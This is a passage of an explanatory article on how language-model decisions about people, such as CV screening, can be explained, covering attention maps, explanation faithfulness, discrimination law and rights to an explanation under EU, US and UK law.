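# Explaining language models' decisions about people: attention maps, word-impact tests, bias detection and legal recourse

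## What it means to explain a language model's decision

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Organisations also use language models to help make decisions about people. A model can sort job applications, help a bank decide on a loan or flag a benefit claim for investigation. Explaining such a decision means saying why the model produced that output for that person. The person may want an explanation in order to challenge the result, and a regulator may want one to find out whether the system treats some groups worse than others.

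The worry that automated selection can discriminate is older than language models. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort its applications. The school used admission files from earlier years as examples, when staff had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced that bias. Amazon reportedly abandoned a tool for screening job applicants because it had learned to favour men from historical data. People affected by such systems rarely see the bias. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that a customer who is refused a loan on a bank's website sees neither the reason nor whether the system refuses a disproportionate share of women.

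### From a CV to a probability

A prompt is the text that someone gives a model. Software first splits it into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may be three or four. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models do this using the transformer, a design that Google researchers proposed in 2017.

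The transformer's characteristic step is attention, in which the model updates the numbers at each position in the text by mixing in information from earlier positions. The model computes how large a share each earlier position gets, and this share is called an attention weight. For example, the numbers for the word "club" at first carry no information about whether the club plays chess or football. In an attention step, the position that holds "club" may draw heavily on "chess" and "women's" and hardly at all on the postcode. Every layer does many of these mixings in parallel, and each layer works on the results of the one before, so by the end a single position holds information from all over the text. Attention weights were an obvious candidate for an explanation because anyone with access to them can display them as colours over the text, in what is called an attention map.

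After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token, which add up to one. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the one after. The pick is normally a random draw weighted by these probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the draw favour the leading candidates more strongly, and at zero the software should take the top one.

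In this invented example, an employer gives a model one CV at a time and asks it to answer "invite" or "reject". One CV has a woman's first name (Anna), a line that reads "women's chess club" and a line about her work experience. The model assigns "invite" a probability of 0.40. The employer interviews only applicants at 0.50 or above, so Anna gets no interview.

The decision also depended on the threshold, which the employer chose. At a threshold of 0.35, the same CV and model would have led to an interview. The company that supplies an AI system is usually called the provider, and the organisation that uses it to make decisions (here, the employer) is called the deployer.

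### Why the same CV can get different answers

If the employer ignores the 0.40 and lets the model answer once, a random draw gives Anna about a 40% chance of "invite" and a 60% chance of "reject". Her result would then depend on luck, and so would any explanation based on that single answer.

Some randomness usually remains in a language model's output even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at this setting GPT-4o mini, now an old model, produced different outputs for an identical prompt about a quarter of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, did so less than a tenth of the time.

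The cause is that computers keep a limited number of digits when they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a computer adds 0.1 to a one followed by twenty zeros, then subtracts the large number again. It returns 0, because it had no digits left to hold the 0.1. If it subtracts the large number from itself before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the software adds numbers. Anna's figure therefore depends very slightly on how busy the server is when her CV arrives.

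A rounding difference usually doesn't change which token a model chooses. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 token choices that a small model made first alone and then in a batch of 32. The leading token changed in 62 of them, and in every case the top two candidates had been nearly tied. But long answers offer many more chances for a change. When the same researchers had a model write out solutions to school maths problems, 53.8% of the solutions differed in at least one token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates that when models reason at length before they answer, a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning.

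Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities themselves by running each prompt 50 times on small models that anyone can download. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely changed between runs. Those between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied more, because several candidate tokens have similar scores in that range and a small change in one score changes their probabilities. Anna's 0.40 is in that range. A change of 0.01 or 0.02 would not move her past the threshold, but it could change the decision for an applicant at 0.49.

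A model's output can also vary because providers can put a new version behind the same name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes. A person who disputes a decision months later may therefore test a different model from the one that made it.

### One decision or the whole system

Anna wants to know why her CV fell short. Researchers call an answer to that question a local explanation, because it concerns one output for one input. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a local explanation as a simpler function that closely matches the model on inputs near the one in question, with a penalty for complexity so that a human can follow it. For Anna, the nearby inputs are CVs that differ from hers in a few words. The function is only meant to cover those CVs, so it may be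 badly wrong about a CV from another profession without being defective.

Neither kind of explanation is a good substitute for the other. An employer could truthfully say that it uses a language model to rate suitability and interviews everyone who scores 0.50 or above, but Anna would still not know what in her CV counted against her. A correct explanation of Anna's rejection would not show how the system treats other women. Atakishiyev and colleagues associate global explanation with studying a model's inner workings, but an auditor can also describe a system from outside, by running thousands of CVs through it and comparing the results for women and men.

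### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the employer's software rejects Anna and tells her that her experience does not match the role. This explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces a human reader. It is faithful only if it reflects what produced the output. If the words "women's chess club" lowered her score and the line about her experience did not, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Most people would find "The hyphen in your address lowered the score" absurd, even if it were true.

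*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness for this reason. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its audience, and faithfulness is how well it matches the way the model actually worked. Most of the danger lies in explanations that are plausible but not faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites experiments in which people often found a model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even though the answer was wrong. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would lead Anna to seek more experience and never bring up the chess club.

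Testing plausibility is fairly easy, since researchers can show people explanations and ask whether they find them convincing. Faithfulness is much harder to test because nobody can observe a model's reasons and compare an explanation with them. Researchers use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the results can vary across tasks and models. Even full access to the model is of limited help. An engineer could accurately list every multiplication that led to the 0.40, but the list would not help Anna understand the decision.

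### What an investigator can get at

The ways a researcher can explain a model's decision depend on their access to the model. Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers set during training, which are different from attention weights. A researcher with the weights can run the model on their own machine, print out its attention weights, and change its internal parts to see the effect. The models that Fu and colleagues tested include two with published weights, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2.

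An investigator with access only to a model's answers sends text through an interface and gets text back. The investigator can change a word in Anna's CV and see whether the answers change, but cannot draw an attention map. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which would let the employer read the 0.40 from a single request.

The strongest models of 2026 are mostly reachable only through an interface, which often limits what developers can set or see. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra always reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers have to remove the settings for temperature and token probabilities from any request with reasoning switched on. They can still switch reasoning off in smaller models in the family, such as GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude models have similar limits. A request that sets the temperature can fail on Claude Haiku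 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that developers cannot turn reasoning off on that model, that the interface leaves out the reasoning text by default, and that a request to reproduce the text in the answer may be refused.

With a model of this kind, the employer has to get the 0.40 by running the same CV many times and recording the share of runs that end in "invite". That share is probably a better figure than the probability of "invite" as the final word. Once a model has written several paragraphs in favour of rejection, that probability is likely to be close to zero, and the uncertainty about Anna lies in which paragraphs the model happened to write.

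Anna usually has the least access. She cannot run altered CVs through the employer's system, she does not know what instructions the employer gave the model along with her CV, and she may not know that a model was involved.

### Discrimination, proxies and recourse

Some reasons for turning a person down are unlawful. Discrimination law protects characteristics such as sex, ethnic origin and religion, and European law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of such a characteristic. If the same CV with a man's name had cleared the threshold, that would suggest direct discrimination. The closest American term is disparate treatment, which differs in that it generally requires intent.

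Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in the US, happens when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. For example, an employer may mark down every applicant with a gap in employment, and this may disadvantage women more than men. Under EU law, the employer can defend the rule by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. Indirect discrimination depends on a rule's effects, whatever the employer intended, and Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that claimants often use statistics to show those effects. A local explanation of Anna's rejection could suggest direct discrimination, but it could hardly establish indirect discrimination, because that depends on how the rule affects a group.

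Hiding the protected characteristic from the model does not solve the problem, because the model can still use proxies, which are not themselves protected characteristics but are correlated with them. Zuiderveen Borgesius, following the American scholars Barocas and Selbst, gives the example of a bank whose system has no data on ethnic origin but learns that people in one postcode tend to default. If the postcode is correlated with ethnic origin, refusing loans there harms an ethnic group. Deleting the postcode, however, may also remove real information about repayment. In Anna's CV, her first name and the word "women's" are sensitive words because they directly signal her sex. Her experience line could act as a proxy if it showed a type of career break more common among women.

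An explanation can help a rejected person in two ways, both called "recourse". Algorithmic recourse is advice on what people could change about themselves to get a different decision, such as working another two years in a similar job. Legal recourse is a person's means of challenging the decision before the decision-maker, a regulator or a court. The same finding can lead to opposite advice. If removing "women's chess club" would lift Anna's score above 0.50, the algorithmic recourse is to delete the line, but a lawyer would tell her to leave it in and keep a copy of the result.

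## What the law entitles a person to be told

Anna cannot run altered CVs through the employer's system, so what she learns about her rejection depends mostly on what the law requires the employer to tell her. That varies with where she lives and what she applied for. Lenders in the United States have had to tell rejected borrowers why since the 1970s, but no general federal law gives rejected job applicants the same right. EU law covers both borrowers and job applicants, but only under conditions that an organisation can sometimes avoid meeting.

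Most of these laws require an explanation to be intelligible to an ordinary person, but fewer clearly require it to be faithful to how the decision was made. This gap matters more with language models than with older scoring systems, because a language model can write a clear, courteous reason for any decision.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Anna's employer turns away everyone below 0.50 without reading further, so her case fits the second example well.

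An organisation may still make such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles anyone to ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, they can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to supply the same information without being asked.

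Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply to the employer's decision if a recruiter reads Anna's CV and treats the 0.40 as one consideration among several. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, notes that European data protection authorities narrowed this exception in 2017 guidelines, which require the human involvement to be meaningful. A recruiter who approves every score does not count. But Anna cannot see how long the recruiter spent on her CV, and the employer has an incentive to describe the review as thorough.

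### When the score itself is the decision

The gap narrowed further when SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, lost a case. SCHUFA had given a woman a credit score, and a lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied information.

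The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain anything useful, because the lender that made the decision did not know the logic behind the score, and SCHUFA, which did, would not have counted as a decision-maker.

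By the same reasoning, a company that sells ready-made CV scores to employers may legally be making the decision, even though a recruiter takes the final step. This is probably not true of a company that supplies only a general-purpose language model. Anna's employer writes the instructions, sets the threshold and generates the score itself, so the employer would normally have the duty to explain.

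The SCHUFA judgment did not settle how much a person can demand to know. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the next case had to answer that question.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

That case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract worth €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

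In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency owed CK more than this. The agency sent nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged the city before the Vienna Administrative Court, and that court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should hand over. The expert's minimum was long:

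- the personal data that the agency had processed about CK, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check all this.

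In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the CJEU confirmed that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation. CK could require the agency to explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The court derived this from the right's purpose, because people cannot effectively put their point of view or contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it.

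The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. An agency that applied one procedure and described another would breach Article 15, however clear the description was. The court also required the explanation to be intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. The engineer's list of every multiplication behind Anna's 0.40 would therefore fail. The court added that the complexity of an operation does not relieve an organisation of its duty to explain.

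The judgment concerned a credit score, and it is unclear what "procedure and principles" means for a language model. The employer can tell Anna which model it used, what instructions it gave, which of her documents the model received and where it set the threshold. This account would be faithful, but it would not explain why her CV scored 0.40.

### Varying the personal data

The court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna judges could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* connects this passage with counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the outcome. Its example is a consumer who would have got the phone contract with one fewer credit card. The court-appointed expert had instead wanted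 information about how the agency computes the score.

Anna's employer could follow the court's suggestion by rescoring her CV with some words changed and telling her that it would have scored above 0.50 without "women's chess club". But the court offered this kind of explanation as an option for the national judges and did not make it a general requirement.

Such an explanation can also be true but leave out the important part. Suppose two more years of experience would also have lifted Anna's score above the threshold. The employer could truthfully report only this, and Anna would never learn about the chess club. The law is unclear about who chooses the variations. On a strict reading of "actually applied", an employer that knew about the chess club and did not disclose it would be in breach, but someone would have to discover the omission before the breach could be challenged.

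People may also read too much into a counterfactual. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) considers a loan applicant who learns what she would have to change and starts changing it. The bank's advice was correct for one altered application, but it may be wrong for every application she could actually submit. She assumes the advice will still hold when she is two years older, but with a complex model it may not. She also can't assume that going further in the recommended direction will keep helping.

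### Who can check the explanation

The Vienna court had also asked whether people must be able to verify what a company tells them, pointing out that the right would be worthless if companies could supply incorrect information. The CJEU gave CK less than the expert had proposed. She can check that the agency's data about her are correct, under a different part of Article 15. The agency must also explain how it arrived at the profile that led to the refusal, if that profile differed from the one it had sent her. But the CJEU did not give her a general right to the formula or to other people's scores.

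The law requires a faithful explanation, but Anna has few means of checking on her own whether she has received one, so most of the checking falls to authorities and courts. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can obtain from a company all the personal data and information it needs.

Companies that object to disclosure usually cite trade secrets, as Dun & Bradstreet did. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance in this way. A company that believes the information contains a trade secret, or another person's protected data, must give that information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see.

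When an employer rents a language model, the provider may be the only one who knows the secret. A court seems unlikely to accept this as a reason to explain nothing, given what the CJEU said about complexity. The employer can at least rerun the model on altered CVs if it has kept the prompt and the provider still offers the same version.

### What Austrian courts did next

CK's own dispute went back to Vienna. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a separate case, in which the Federal Administrative Court applied the new judgment on 28 May 2025. The complainant had gone to the data protection authority in December 2018 after receiving a three-page answer from a credit agency. The agency denied making automated decisions and claimed trade secrecy, but it never specified which information was secret, despite the court's repeated requests.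 It emerged during the proceedings that the agency had given other companies a score of 2.02 for the complainant, meaning very good creditworthiness. Almost six and a half years after the complaint, the court ordered the agency to provide a compliant explanation within four weeks or face enforcement.

In a decision published by the privacy group noyb (2025), Austria's data protection authority found that a credit agency had violated a man's rights under Article 22(1) by automatically calculating a risk score and passing it on. It also found that the agency had breached its duties to inform him.

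The country's Supreme Administrative Court has since limited who is entitled to an explanation. On 11 June 2026 it annulled a ruling in favour of a man who wanted his credit score explained (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company had looked up the score in 2019, and the lower court had ruled for him because such a score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by instalments or invoice. The Supreme Administrative Court held that Article 15(1)(h) requires a concrete automated decision that had a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and that the lower court had not established one.

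Anna can point to a concrete decision, so this limit would not defeat her claim. She might still have to show that the decision was automated, which only the employer knows. The ruling is a greater obstacle for people who suspect that a poor score keeps being used against them but cannot name an occasion when it harmed them.

### Will Article 22 change?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. The existing text gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, which data protection authorities read as a prohibition with exceptions. The proposed text lists when organisations may make such decisions. It also clarifies that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make the contract exception easier for employers and lenders to use.

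Parliament and the member states have to agree before any of this becomes law. Austria's data protection authority expected agreement to take at least two to three years (Datenschutzbehörde, *Newsletter Nr. 03/25*, 2025). In October 2026 Rijo still described the original Article 22 as the law in force.

### Credit under the new consumer directive

Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers in the EU a more specific right to an explanation. The directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026 through each country's national law. If a creditor's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), the explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects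 on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and ask the creditor to review the decision.

Because the directive uses the word "involves", a consumer keeps the right even when a bank employee makes the final decision, whereas under Article 22 of the GDPR the employee's role would often remove it. It is less certain that the explanation must be faithful. The directive's emphasis is on the consumer understanding the explanation, and it has no equivalent of "actually applied". But its term "logic" is taken from the GDPR, and a court would probably interpret it the same way.

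Górski doubts that technical explanations help consumers much, even when they are accurate. For example, an applicant might learn that their age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection, but not whether the law allowed the bank to consider age. Górski therefore wants the right to an explanation to include a legal justification for the decision alongside the technical explanation.

There is a good case for adding a justification to the technical explanation, but it would be a poor substitute for it. A bank's lawyers can write a sound justification for refusing almost any marginal applicant without knowing what affected the model's score. If the applicant's age lowered the score, only the technical explanation would show it.

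### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains its own right to an explanation, in Article 86. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a "high-risk" AI system. Annex III of the Act lists these systems, including those that employers use to filter job applications and those that authorities use to assess benefit claims. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

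Like the new credit rule, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. If a recruiter had read Anna's CV with the 0.40 beside it, the GDPR might not entitle Anna to any explanation, but Article 86 could still apply. Article 86(3) excludes cases where other EU law already provides the right. Górski concludes that Article 86 therefore does not apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the credit directive applies instead.

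The right under Article 86 covers less than the GDPR right. An employer might argue that it has explained the system's role by writing that a language model rated all CVs and that a recruiter read the best fifty. That statement could be true and reveal nothing about the chess club. "The main elements of the decision taken" may require more, but the article does not mention the model's logic or the procedure it actually applied. A false explanation would hardly be meaningful, so whatever the deployer has to disclose must presumably be true. It is doubtful that the deployer has to disclose why the model produced its score.

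The start date of the right to an explanation is surprisingly hard to establish. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force that July, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX, and the regulation does not mention it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates. Formally, then, the EU postponed the duties around high-risk systems but left the start date of the right to an explanation unchanged.

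In practice, the right may cover few systems, if any, before December 2027. The regulation postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains Article 6, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that the list already exists. Both readings are defensible. The regulation also postponed the deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them, so even on the applicant's reading, people may not know that they have something to ask about.

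Another amendment, which could matter for longer, exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that date. As worded, the exemption covers the whole Act, which would include Article 86. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private employer could go on using an unchanged recruitment tool indefinitely. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the regulation leaves open how large a change has to be. Providers often replace their language models, so how many tools stay exempt will depend on whether putting a new model into an old recruitment tool counts as a significant design change.

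### The United States

People who are refused credit have the strongest right to an explanation in American law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the "principal reasons" and does not allow a lender to say only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

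The official commentary on Regulation B explicitly requires faithful explanations. A lender's stated reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason. This applies even if the applicant cannot see how the factor relates to creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. If a hyphen in the address was a principal reason a language model marked down an application, the lender would have to disclose it.

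A US lender does not need to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can comply by listing "length of employment" without saying whether two more years would have helped. American borrowers are therefore entitled to a short list of the factors that actually counted against them, while the CJEU requires an explanation that a person can understand and use.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that both the wording and the purposes of the law require faithful reasons. They show that this does not settle which reasons to list, because researchers have several mathematical criteria for faithfulness, and two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. A US bank has proposed a procedure that estimates how much each factor contributed to the score and compares possible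 notices by the average contribution of the factors in them. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting supports some of the choices in this procedure and leaves others open. So two lenders with the same model could send the same applicant different reasons, and each could defend its list as faithful.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, published two circulars that applied them to complex models. The first, from 2022, explained that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying that its algorithm is too complicated to understand. The second, from 2023, warned lenders against picking the nearest reason from a standard checklist if it did not reflect the real one. The bureau withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Act, Regulation B and the commentary remained in force, so a lender that uses a language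 model must still give specific and accurate reasons.

For a job applicant such as Anna, state law matters more. California's rules on automated decision-making technology, which Rijo dates to 1 January 2027, cover significant decisions about employment, lending, housing, education and healthcare. They apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. On request, a business has to explain in plain language how the technology processed the person's information to produce its output, and how the business used that output in the decision. This comes close to what the CJEU required, because the explanation has to describe the process actually used. But the business may leave out trade secrets without showing them to a court, whereas in Europe it would have to put them before a court first.

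Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have given people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how much and in what way an AI system had contributed to it. Lawmakers postponed that law and then passed SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by automated means alone if they provide certain safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use special categories of data, such as health or ethnicity.

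The new articles define a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. The organisation has to give the person information about the decision, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The separate right of access still includes meaningful information about the logic involved. However, the CJEU decided CK's case after the UK had left the EU, so British courts may take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it. British courts will have to decide for themselves whether a British employer must explain the procedure it "actually applied" or can satisfy the law with a clear general description.

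### The rights side by side

A recruiter's involvement can exempt a decision from some of these laws but not others, so someone in Anna's position should first check when each right applies.

| Law | Trigger | Content of the explanation | Faithful or only intelligible? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which a third party draws strongly | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Both, according to the CJEU | Since May 2018; judgment of February 2025 |
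| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessment that involves automated processing | Logic, risks, significance and effects on the decision | Intelligible; probably faithful too | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, if no other EU law gives the right | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | Intelligible; unclear whether it extends to the reasons for a score | Formally 2 August 2026; perhaps without effect until December 2027 |
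| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refusal of credit or similar adverse action, by any method | Specific principal reasons, without how or why they counted | Faithful | Since the 1970s; circulars withdrawn May 2025 |
| California's rules | Significant decision in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | How the technology processed the person's data, and how the business used the output | Both, apart from trade secrets | 1 January 2027 |
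| UK GDPR, Articles 15 and 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and the logic involved | Intelligible; faithfulness not settled | 5 February 2026 |

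## Reading attention maps

If Anna's employer runs a model with published weights on its own computers, it can save the attention weights as the model processes her CV, colour each word by its attention weight and send her the picture. This attention map comes from the calculation that produced her 0.40, and she could read it without any mathematics, so at first sight it would suit the CJEU's requirements well. If her experience line were dark red and "women's chess club" nearly white, she would probably conclude that she was refused an interview because of her experience. That conclusion could easily be wrong, because an attention weight is only one part of the calculation and the employer has to make several choices to produce the picture.

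### From scores to weights

For each position in the text, the model holds a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention step first computes three new vectors from it: a query, a key and a value. The query at one position and the key at another determine how much the second position's value contributes to the output at the first.

To find out how much position i draws on position j, the model first computes a score:

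sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The dot means that the model multiplies the query and the key entry by entry and adds up the results, so the score is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. The number of entries in each vector is d, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. A formula known as softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

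aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ)]

Here exp(s) is the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power s. It is always positive, so every weight is positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to one. The total stops at position i because a generative model, which writes text from left to right, cannot use later positions. The model then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results.

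Suppose the model is about to write "invite" or "reject" and can draw on only three tokens: a comma, "women's" and "chess". Their scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A map would show the comma as by far the most important token. But the value vectors also differ in length, and a short vector adds little to the sum even with a large weight.

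| Token | Score | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "women's" | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.49 |
| "chess" | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

The comma has the highest weight but contributes least. "Women's" contributes about seven times as much, although it would appear much fainter on the map.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed colouring tokens by the last column instead. (They measure the value vector after one further matrix multiplication, which the example leaves out.) The length of a vector is called its norm, so this is a norm-based map. They compared the two kinds of map on BERT, an early transformer that reads a whole text at once, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The weight maps showed very large weights on full stops, commas and the marker that separates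 two paragraphs, but these tokens contributed little on the norm-based maps. For the separating marker, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so a high weight tended to go with a short vector. For ordinary words it was −0.06, practically no relationship.

Norm-based maps are a clear improvement and take little extra work, since anyone who can save the weights can also save the value vectors. But weights and lengths are never negative, so neither kind of map shows whether "women's" moved the model towards "invite" or "reject". If two words have long vectors that point in opposite directions, the vectors cancel out in the sum, but a norm-based map would still colour both words dark.

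### Which head and which layer

Each layer runs several attention calculations side by side, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, and that the largest model in that family has 16,128 heads in total. Even the 8B model therefore produces 1,024 maps of Anna's CV for a single position.

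Maps from different heads can differ completely. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave a small model a report on an American football game and asked for the length of one kicker's shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards and added that he had made three, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 put high weights on exactly those three numbers in the report, while a head in layer 6 and another in layer 25 put theirs on seemingly unrelated parts.

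There are so many attention maps that an employer could probably find one that highlights Anna's experience and another that highlights the chess club. A person shown only one of these maps couldn't tell from it that the employer had selected it.

Averaging over all heads removes this choice, but it gives a head that picks out the relevant words the same weight as each of the hundreds that do something else. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe simple averages as unreliable. They also cite earlier work in which attention-based scores were accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others, so an employer cannot assume that a method that worked on one model will work on its replacement.

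Whoever makes an attention map also has to decide where in the output to start. If the model answers with one word, the obvious place is the position just before it. If the model first writes three paragraphs of reasoning, the final word may draw mostly on those paragraphs, and a map that starts there could show almost no attention to the CV. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish between finding which parts of the supplied text influenced the output and finding which parts of the model's own reasoning influenced its final answer.

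### Rollout and flow

Choosing a layer is also difficult because each position takes in information from other words. By layer 20, the position of "club" also contains information from "women's" and "chess", so a high weight on it is a weight on the mixture, but the map shows it as a weight on "club" alone.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, devised two ways to trace the weights back through the layers to the original words. The first, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes between two positions. It has to allow for the fact that a transformer adds the result of each attention step to what the position already held. Rollout assumes that the old content and the new content count equally:

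A(l) = 0.5 W(l) + 0.5 I

W(l) is the table of attention weights in layer l, averaged over its heads. I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which stands for each position keeping its own content. Multiplying these tables from the last layer, L, down to the first gives the rollout:

R = A(L) × A(L−1) × … × A(1)

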